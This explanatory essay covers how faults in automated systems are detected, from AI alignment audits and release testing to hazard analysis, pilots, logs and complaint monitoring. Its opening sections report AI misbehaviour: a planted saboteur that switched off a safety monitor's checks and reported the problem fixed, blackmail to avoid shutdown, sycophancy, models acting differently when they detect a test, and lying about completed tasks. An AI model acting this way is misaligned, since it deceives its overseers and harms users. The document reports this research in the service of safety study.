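Researchers have also tried to automate the search. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, solved the original game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

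Testing one planted objective reveals little about others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was correct. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied texts for the target model to continue. Tools that examined internal activity helped with some models but did less well overall.

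The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing, the tool gave little or no advantage over ordinary chat. The model in the original game had also learned from descriptive documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a model with an accidental fault.

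Anthropic has tested its release audit on models with planted faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. One saboteur, told to repair a crashing safety monitor, switched off the monitor's checks and reported the problem fixed.

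On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary, partly because all five models misbehaved in other ways. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so the result is encouraging only for models that make little effort to hide what they do.

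### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI faced a similar choice between overall scores and individual impressions when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

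The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour replies that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

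OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model. They didn't identify sycophancy as such, but some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to weigh these impressions against favourable measurements. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was less independent than it looked, because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would probably do well in the trial.

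The first sign of the problem was available before the release, which OpenAI began on Thursday 24 April and completed on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and the behaviour stopped around 29 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could affect a great many.

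This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, but it includes unflattering details such as the decision to overrule the testers. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. A test suite covering every clause of the Model Spec would have included sycophancy from the start.

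### Training on the test

Once a company has a test for a fault, it can train its models to pass that test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects behaviour outside the test. Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue its goal by unethical means. In one, Claude learns from company emails that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail them.

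Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, and the rate fell to 15%. Training on replies that also explained the ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of situations, so the test results alone would have overstated the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

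The same pattern appeared in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Training material that looked less like the test worked better. One set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, matched the results of the large set of artificial dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it did best on the wider audit. Claude had rewritten each answer in this set after being given the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail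 rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods generalise, and they tested them mainly on Anthropic's smaller models. They also warn that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. The methods may become less effective as models grow more capable, although the researchers have seen no evidence of this so far. To find out whether training has worked, a developer therefore needs some tests that weren't used to choose the training material.

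Even an unfamiliar test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some tests of model behaviour. A good score may then show only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Testers may not be able to tell this from the answers, so they have a strong reason to make their tests resemble ordinary use.

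### Tests made from real conversations

Developers can test for misbehaviour before release by replaying earlier users' conversations through a new model, as Williams and colleagues did to forecast rates of misbehaviour. When they asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it identified nearly all the conventional tests but classified replayed conversations much like real ones.

Replayed conversations also predicted changes after release better than OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports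 that the median error across all the rate forecasts was a factor of 1.5, but says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The method may also reveal faults that no one was looking for. Calculator hacking, in which the model pretends to search the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search through replayed conversations and found that it would have detected the behaviour before release. But this was a single, fairly common fault that they already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about how many new faults the method would catch.

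Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files, websites and other programs. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judging model then saw a real session alongside an imitation and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services, the judge chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, so it did little better than guessing.

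Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools or completed tasks, were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

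They also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and the order closely matched published results from Petri, an automated audit that invents high-stakes situations. Both methods may be detecting the same serious tendencies, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may instead mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. If so, a model could improve its ranking without becoming any less likely to do something catastrophic.

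Testers who use realistic conversations still need to know what to look for. If OpenAI had replayed its users' conversations through the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, many of the replies would probably have been sycophantic. But OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and an automated search for new faults might have missed replies that were merely too agreeable.

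## Hazard analyses and pilots: attempts to foresee harm

In a hazard analysis, a team names the outcomes it most wants to avoid and works out how the system could cause them, if possible before anyone has built it. This differs from release testing, which starts from the system's answers. In a later pilot, the finished system runs on a limited number of real cases, so that mistakes turn up while there are still few of them.

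### How each part can break

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a system into parts. For each part, engineers ask how it can fail, what the failure would do and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to deal with first. Suppose a benefit agency's payment file never reaches the bank. This failure is severe (8) and happens now and then (3), but it is easy to detect because thousands of claimants would ring the same morning (2), so the product is 48. A corrupted date that stops one person's payment is less severe (6) and rarer (2), but nobody may notice it for months (9). Its product is 108, so the agency would deal with it first.

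The method suits valves and relays, whose failure rates engineers can measure. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that software and people don't fail at random in the way needed to calculate such probabilities. Even for hardware, the estimates can be very wrong. The maker of one aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

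A larger problem is that accidents can happen when no part has failed. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so the device disabled the rental cars during crossings. Nobody could drive them off when the ferries docked, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

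The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs produced false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The programmers had also set this part of the software to start running early, to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Jackson and Zave's terms, W was missing a known fact about the world.

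### Which commands would be unsafe

Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, either a person or a program, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out the analysis in four steps, which a benefit agency could apply to its 28-day rule.

1. **Define the purpose.** The agency lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a claimant going without money she is entitled to, or public money going to people who have moved away. It then names the hazards, the states of the system that can lead to those losses. One is "the payment is stopped while the claimant is entitled to it".
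2. **Model the control structure.** The team draws who controls what. Legislators set the rule, officials write guidance, and the program tells the payment system to pay or stop. Feedback runs the other way, through claimants' reports, clerks' entries and appeals. The drawing may reveal that no hospital ever informs the program of an admission, or that appeals never reach the official who wrote the guidance.
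3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe, as in the table below.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** For each unsafe command, the team asks why a controller might give it, or why a correct command might have no effect.

| How a command can be unsafe | The command "stop the payment" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The claimant has emigrated and the money keeps coming |
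| Somebody gives it | The claimant is in hospital |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program stops the payment before the claimant can answer a letter |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The claimant has proved she is at home, but the stop remains in force |

The program might stop the hospital patient's payment because its records have no field for the reason for an absence. It might also treat a missing return date as continued absence and cut off a claimant who is already home. The team turns each scenario into a requirement. For example, the program must check with the claimant before it acts on a missing date.

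Analysts using FMEA could also have caught the missing date if they had counted the clerk as a part that can fail. They would probably have missed the hospital patient, because in that case every part works as designed. The second row of the table is for cases where a stop would be wrong even though the program issued it as designed. Someone still has to think of hospitals, and which stops count as wrong depends on whose losses the agency listed.

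### Comparing the methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, in less time and for less money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found its cause. Hiding the accident is a good design because it keeps hindsight from influencing the analysis. But the claim comes from the method's developers, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details. A longer list of scenarios is also more likely to include the one that happened, so a fair test would count the scenarios that don't correspond to a real hazard.

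The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, gave a less favorable assessment after evaluating traditional and newer methods on digital controls for nuclear plants. Engineers in that field usually rely on fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures. The institute concluded that no single method in its existing form could deal with all the hazards of such systems, and suggested combining two established ones. Sandia National Laboratories then built a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

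Other comparisons also differ. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a collision avoidance system for cars. The results were broadly similar, though FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, which asks what happens if each function goes wrong. A document from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, also says STPA can be more effective for causes that lie in the system as a whole.

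None of this shows how often either method foresees real accidents. But the analyses have sometimes changed decisions. Kim and Lundteigen report in *STPA to Subsea* that an STPA of a missile defence system found flaws that delayed its deployment by six months.

### Amsterdam's fraud model

A hazard analysis covers only the problems its analysts think of. A pilot can also reveal problems nobody anticipated because it uses real cases, but this exposes some real people to those problems.

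In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and the city wanted to run fewer investigations and choose them better. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age.

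The city also had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

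The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on everyone else by the others. The share of applicants wrongly flagged is the share flagged times the share of flags that are wrong, so for Dutch applicants it is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. If the model flags one group more often, equalizing the share of applicants wrongly flagged (third row) makes the share of flags that are wrong (second row) unequal. The city chose to equalize the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

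Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, which investigators rechecked without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. The developers then changed the weights of the training examples, so that cases worth investigating counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. On the old applications, the difference by nationality almost disappeared. In the national algorithm register, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose cases better than staff did.

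The live pilot in 2023 contradicted both claims. Across nearly 1,600 applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training examples were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been due to chance because the trial was so small.

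In November 2023 the city's head of social affairs stopped the project, although some of the team wanted another year. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The pilot worked as a test because the city had said beforehand what would count as success and an official was willing to act on a bad result. But the city went back to using caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

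In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, had asked the city to drop the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had foreseen discrimination but not which groups it would affect. The city's checks hadn't covered parents. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality had widened the difference.

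### Child benefit and flight records

Amsterdam ended its project after the pilot failed. Britain's tax authority considered its pilot a success, then changed the procedure before expanding it.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants who move abroad usually stop being eligible, but many don't report the move, and HMRC may not hear from a family until the child turns 16. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these claimants using the Home Office's travel records. The records came mainly from passenger details collected before departure, so they included people who booked a flight but never took it.

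In the 2024 pilot, the Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with its flight data and identified 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax, and removed 527 people who appeared to be still working in the UK. After some other checks, HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the country.

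HMRC found 61% of the claimants in the pilot ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and estimated that the scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent. It had also suspended payments to 1,411 claimants who were eligible. This harm was visible in the pilot, but HMRC judged the pilot mainly by the fraud and error it found. In assessing the effect on eligible people, HMRC predicted only a "small additional administrational burden". An earlier ministerial answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, had put the number of eligible people in the pilot lower, at 933.

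Three things changed before the rollout in August 2025:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Search for UK employment | Before HMRC contacted anyone | At the end of the enquiry, after the suspension |
| Form for people who had flown to Europe | 14 questions | 73 questions |
| Period covered by the travel data | 12 months | Five years |

Staff agreed on the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The longer form was meant to collect information about claimants' rights under the Brexit agreement, but nobody tested it. The change to five years was unplanned, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun. It meant, among other things, that HMRC could question a claim because of an absence before the child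 was born.

Ministers gave different accounts of why the check was missing. The answer that gave the figure of 933 said the check had been "inadvertently omitted", while another ministerial answer, *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), said HMRC had removed it to streamline the process. The audit office's more detailed account of the workshop leaves little doubt that the removal was deliberate. No senior official was responsible for approving it, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

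HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments at once. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that at the end of July 2026 about 14,400 claimants were eligible, 9,300 were not, and about 100 cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible. Many people there fly out of the UK and return through Dublin and across the land border, so the flight data doesn't record their return.

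These totals aren't exact counts of right and wrong suspensions, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have let some ineligible claimants through. Still, about six in ten suspensions were wrong, although the government had said when the problem came to light that it expected most to be correct, based on the pilot.

The missing PAYE check explains only part of this. A simplified version that HMRC applied afterwards cleared 5,327 claimants, or 37% of those who turned out to be eligible. Most of the other 9,000 or so would probably have lost their payments even under the pilot's procedure, for example because they were self-employed or not in paid work. Suspending payments first and asking afterwards had been part of the scheme from the start, and it is the kind of command that analysts are meant to question in the third row of the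 STPA table.

The pilot might also have exposed the problem in Northern Ireland. If claimants there made up the same share of enquiries in the pilot as in the rollout, the pilot included about 130 of them, though the PAYE check may have removed some. That would have been enough to show a pattern if anyone had sorted the results by region.

By the week beginning 29 September, calls from affected claimants had reached 13% of the open enquiries, up from 4% two weeks earlier. HMRC recognised in mid-October that it had to act. In the week beginning 20 October it opened another 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week, and it stopped opening them at the end of the month. By mid-November it had reinstated the payments that the PAYE check cleared, and by the end of December it had settled 93% of the eligible claims. It later paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people in total.

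### Exam grades in England

Some systems can't be piloted. When England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, had a few months to find another way to grade a single year's pupils. Teachers suggested a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most A-level groups, Ofqual's model did not use the suggested grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's recent results and the pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades in the teachers' rank order.

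An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could therefore miss the top grade however good her own work was. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades because they had too few pupils for reliable statistics, and such groups were more common in private schools.

Outsiders foresaw much of this. In April the Royal Statistical Society offered independent statisticians to advise Ofqual, but the two sides could not agree on confidentiality terms. In July the House of Commons Education Committee warned that the system could disadvantage poorer pupils, and asked Ofqual to publish the model before the results. Days before the results were released, newspapers reported an estimate that nearly 40% of the teachers' A-level grades would be lowered.

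On 13 August the model lowered 39% of the teachers' grades. Four days later the government gave way and let pupils have the teacher's grade if it was higher. The critics could see from the general description of the method, without the pupils' data, that a pupil's grade would depend on strangers who had attended the same school.

Ofqual could reply that the model kept national results in line with earlier years, as it was designed to do. The teachers' grades were much more generous overall. The gap was between the design aim and what pupils expected a grade to mean, and further accuracy testing against past national results would not have closed it.

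### Recalls of medical devices

The cases so far are individual examples, but records of medical devices make it possible to ask whether systems that skip a trial do worse later. In the United States, most AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the existing device may itself have little clinical evidence.

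Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices with American recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for medical specialty, period of clearance and type of manufacturer, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

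*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link between clinical studies and fewer recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of approval. Devices with a clinical study were again recalled less often, at 2.6% against 7.8% for those without one. But devices that combine software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone, at 12.1% against 2.1%. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical combined device had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it didn't, with uncertainty ranges that overlapped almost completely.

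Neither study can show that a trial would have prevented a recall. Makers who run trials may also be more careful in other ways, and recalls happen only for faults that somebody noticed. Ren and colleagues' most informative finding may be that the most frequently reported problems among recalled devices involved people not using the device as its maker expected. Running old scans through the software can't reveal such problems, but a trial with working clinicians might.

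### Why foresight comes late

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* describes a dilemma that pilots are meant to ease. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, others depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

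Amsterdam more or less followed that advice, since it could abandon Smart Check after 1,600 applications. Ofqual couldn't do the same, because universities were allocating places within days of the results. But the exam grades also don't fit a simple reading of the dilemma. People outside Ofqual had already described the effects by July 2020, and those with the power to change the model did not act on the warnings in time.

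Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts can affect one another in ways nobody anticipated (complexity), and one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling). His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined and the operators couldn't tell from their instruments what was happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. Perrow concluded that society should give up some of these technologies, including nuclear power.

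Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that seemed to escape this fate. Serious accidents were rare on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, though both are complex and fast-moving. The researchers found that staff reported small errors without fear of punishment, constantly checked one another's work, and deferred in a crisis to whoever knew most about the problem; on a carrier's deck, for example, even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

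The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow gave no accident rate, so a long quiet period doesn't refute him, and a carrier with a good record may have been lucky. Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many more close calls than the good record suggested, and mostly agreed with Perrow. Leveson's objection that reliable people and parts can perfectly carry out a bad design applies to both theories. The temporary staff at HMRC did this when they sent the letters and suspended the payments as instructed.

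Perrow's second condition does suggest a practical remedy of putting time between a decision and its effect. HMRC did this when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to answer before HMRC suspends anything, and a further month before it makes a final decision. HMRC also restored the early PAYE check, added ferry and rail records, and began with only 50 new cases a week.

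By late July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants. That share may rise, because in the first rollout HMRC cleared eligible families much sooner than it confirmed that others were ineligible. The travel records still flag many families who are entitled to the benefit, but those who answer the first letter in time keep receiving payments while HMRC checks.

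## What logs, complaints and incident reports reveal in live systems

HMRC learned from telephone calls that it was stopping payments to families entitled to them. Once a system is deciding real cases, evidence of a gap can come from its own logs, from complaints and appeals, or from the incident reports that some regulators require. By then the system has usually wronged somebody, and what matters in practice is how many more people it wrongs before anyone sees the pattern.

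### What a decision log must hold

To find out why an automated system made a decision, an investigator needs enough information to repeat it. Suppose a claimant who spent five weeks in hospital asks in June why her payment stopped in March. If the log holds only "payment stopped, 14 March", nobody can tell whether the program misread a date, ran an outdated rule or applied the official's guidance exactly.

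| Entry | The claimant's case | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood that day | Left home on 13 February, no return date | A clerk may have corrected the record since |
| Version of the rules or model | Release 4.2 | The agency may have replaced it by June |
| Intermediate values | 29 days of absence | They show how the program counted |
| Output | Payment stopped from 14 March | It can be compared with what the bank did |
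| Reason | Absence over 28 days, under paragraph 7 of the guidance | It leads to the text that counts hospital stays as absence |
| Human changes | None | A clerk might have overruled the program |

With the reason on file, the agency can also search for everyone else whose payment stopped under paragraph 7. But it can't tell which of them were in hospital if the program has no field for why a claimant was away.

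For a language model, the log needs to include the model version, the full text the model received (including the developer's standing instructions), and every action it took. The reasons for those actions are harder to record because a model's stated reasoning can differ from what it does. Claude Opus 5, for example, reasoned that it should leave a colleague's work alone and then opened the file.

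*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) lists the information that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, requested from the driverless-car company Waymo when investigating its cars' behaviour near school buses. For each incident, the regulator asked for the time, the place and a software version precise enough to identify individual updates. It also asked when the car had requested help from a remote worker. It wanted video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do, with a brief explanation of each decision.

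A complete log is of little use to people who can't see it. The branch managers accused by the British Post Office, for example, couldn't see its supplier's error records.

### The missing ballots in Humboldt County

A log can also leave out the event that matters. In the election of 4 November 2008, Humboldt County in northern California counted its paper ballots with scanners and a program called GEMS, made by Premier Election Solutions. Staff scanned the ballots in batches called decks, which the program numbered from zero. If staff deleted a later deck, perhaps to rescan it, GEMS could also delete deck zero without telling them. In Humboldt it dropped 197 ballots, all from one precinct in Eureka, and the county certified its results without them.

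Volunteers from the Humboldt County Election Transparency Project found the error. With the county registrar's support, they put the paper ballots through an ordinary scanner and counted the images with the project's own software. Their total didn't match the official one, which led to the discovery of the missing deck.

Debra Bowen, then California's Secretary of State, investigated and reported to the federal Election Assistance Commission in March 2009 that GEMS recorded nothing in any log when it deleted a deck. It also gave some decks the wrong date and time, and it let operators erase certain audit logs. Even an investigator who suspected a lost deck could not have confirmed the loss from the log. Premier had known about the fault since 2004 and had told some users how to avoid it, but the registrar said she never received the advice.

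The volunteers' scan worked because it used the paper ballots and nothing that GEMS had stored. California requires a hand count of 1% of precincts, which is also independent of GEMS, but it has only about a 1 in 100 chance of including any particular precinct. The Humboldt County Civil Grand Jury's *Humboldt County Elections Integrity* lists both checks for the November 2022 election, so the volunteers were still scanning 14 years later.

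Redheaded Blackbelt's *Oops* (2026) carries a county's announcement that on 4 May 2026 its staff found 596 sealed ballots from the previous November in a locked drop box. There were too few to change the result. An independent scan could have matched the official count exactly and still missed these ballots, because they never reached the counting room. A log of when staff last emptied each box might have revealed the omission on election night.

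### An alarm that depends on appeals

When a log doesn't show a gap, an agency may still learn of it through complaints from the people it has wronged. A common way to monitor complaints is a control chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. The agency plots the number of complaints each week and issues an alert when that number falls outside the range that chance would explain.

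Suppose the benefit agency makes 4,000 decisions a week, and claimants normally get 1% of them overturned on appeal. The average is 40 a week. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation is √(4,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 6.3. Shewhart's usual limit is three standard deviations above the average:

40 + 3 × 6.3 ≈ 59

With nothing wrong, the count will reach this limit about once in seven years, so staff have good reason to take an alarm seriously.

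Suppose a faulty update wrongs 80 more people every week. If they all appeal and win, the weekly count of successful appeals rises to about 120 and triggers the alarm in the first week. If only one in ten of them appeals, the count is 48, which is too low to trigger it.

| Share of the 80 who appeal | Expected count | Chance of an alarm in any one week |
|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | Practically certain |
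| Half | 80 | More than 99% |
| A quarter | 60 | A little better than even |
| One in ten | 48 | About one in 15 |

In the last case, the agency would wait an average of 15 weeks for its alarm, and by then the update would have wronged about 1,200 people. The fault is equally bad in all four rows, but the chart measures the fault multiplied by people's willingness to appeal, and a patient just out of hospital may not have the energy to file an appeal.

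Adding up successful appeals over several weeks helps, because a steady excess accumulates faster than random variation. Over six weeks the normal total is 240 and the alarm limit is about 286. Eight extra successful appeals a week bring the expected total to 288, so the chance of an alarm is about even, but by then 480 people have been wronged.

Counting successful appeals separately for each group can reveal a problem much sooner. If hospital patients normally win one appeal every few weeks, eight in a week would stand out. But the agency would have to know which claimants had been in hospital.

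Even if everyone appeals, this chart counts only overturned decisions. Reviewers who follow the official's guidance will reject the hospital patients' appeals, so the count won't rise. The agency should therefore also chart the number of appeals it receives, which rises whether or not the reviewers agree with them. That number would also show the problem sooner, since an appeal may take months to decide.

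### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The rule is a safety property, so a camera on the bus can catch each violation. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's school district put such cameras on all its buses in 2016. In the autumn of 2025, the cameras repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped buses.

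Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, as saying that its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The district reviewed its footage only after a similar incident in Atlanta became public, and it eventually found 20 violations since the school year began in August. Like the claimants who don't appeal, the drivers filed no reports, but the cameras had recorded the violations.

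NHTSA also learned of the problem from a media report about Atlanta. When it opened an investigation in October, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo had already seen signs in its own data. It describes the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the NHTSA form it used to notify the regulator of a recall. The cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The features had not caused this before the release. The aims of stopping for a school bus and keeping out of its way conflicted only when both applied, as with the benefit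 agency's exceptions for patients and prisoners.

| Date | Event, according to Waymo |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which reached most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of such events and find the cause |
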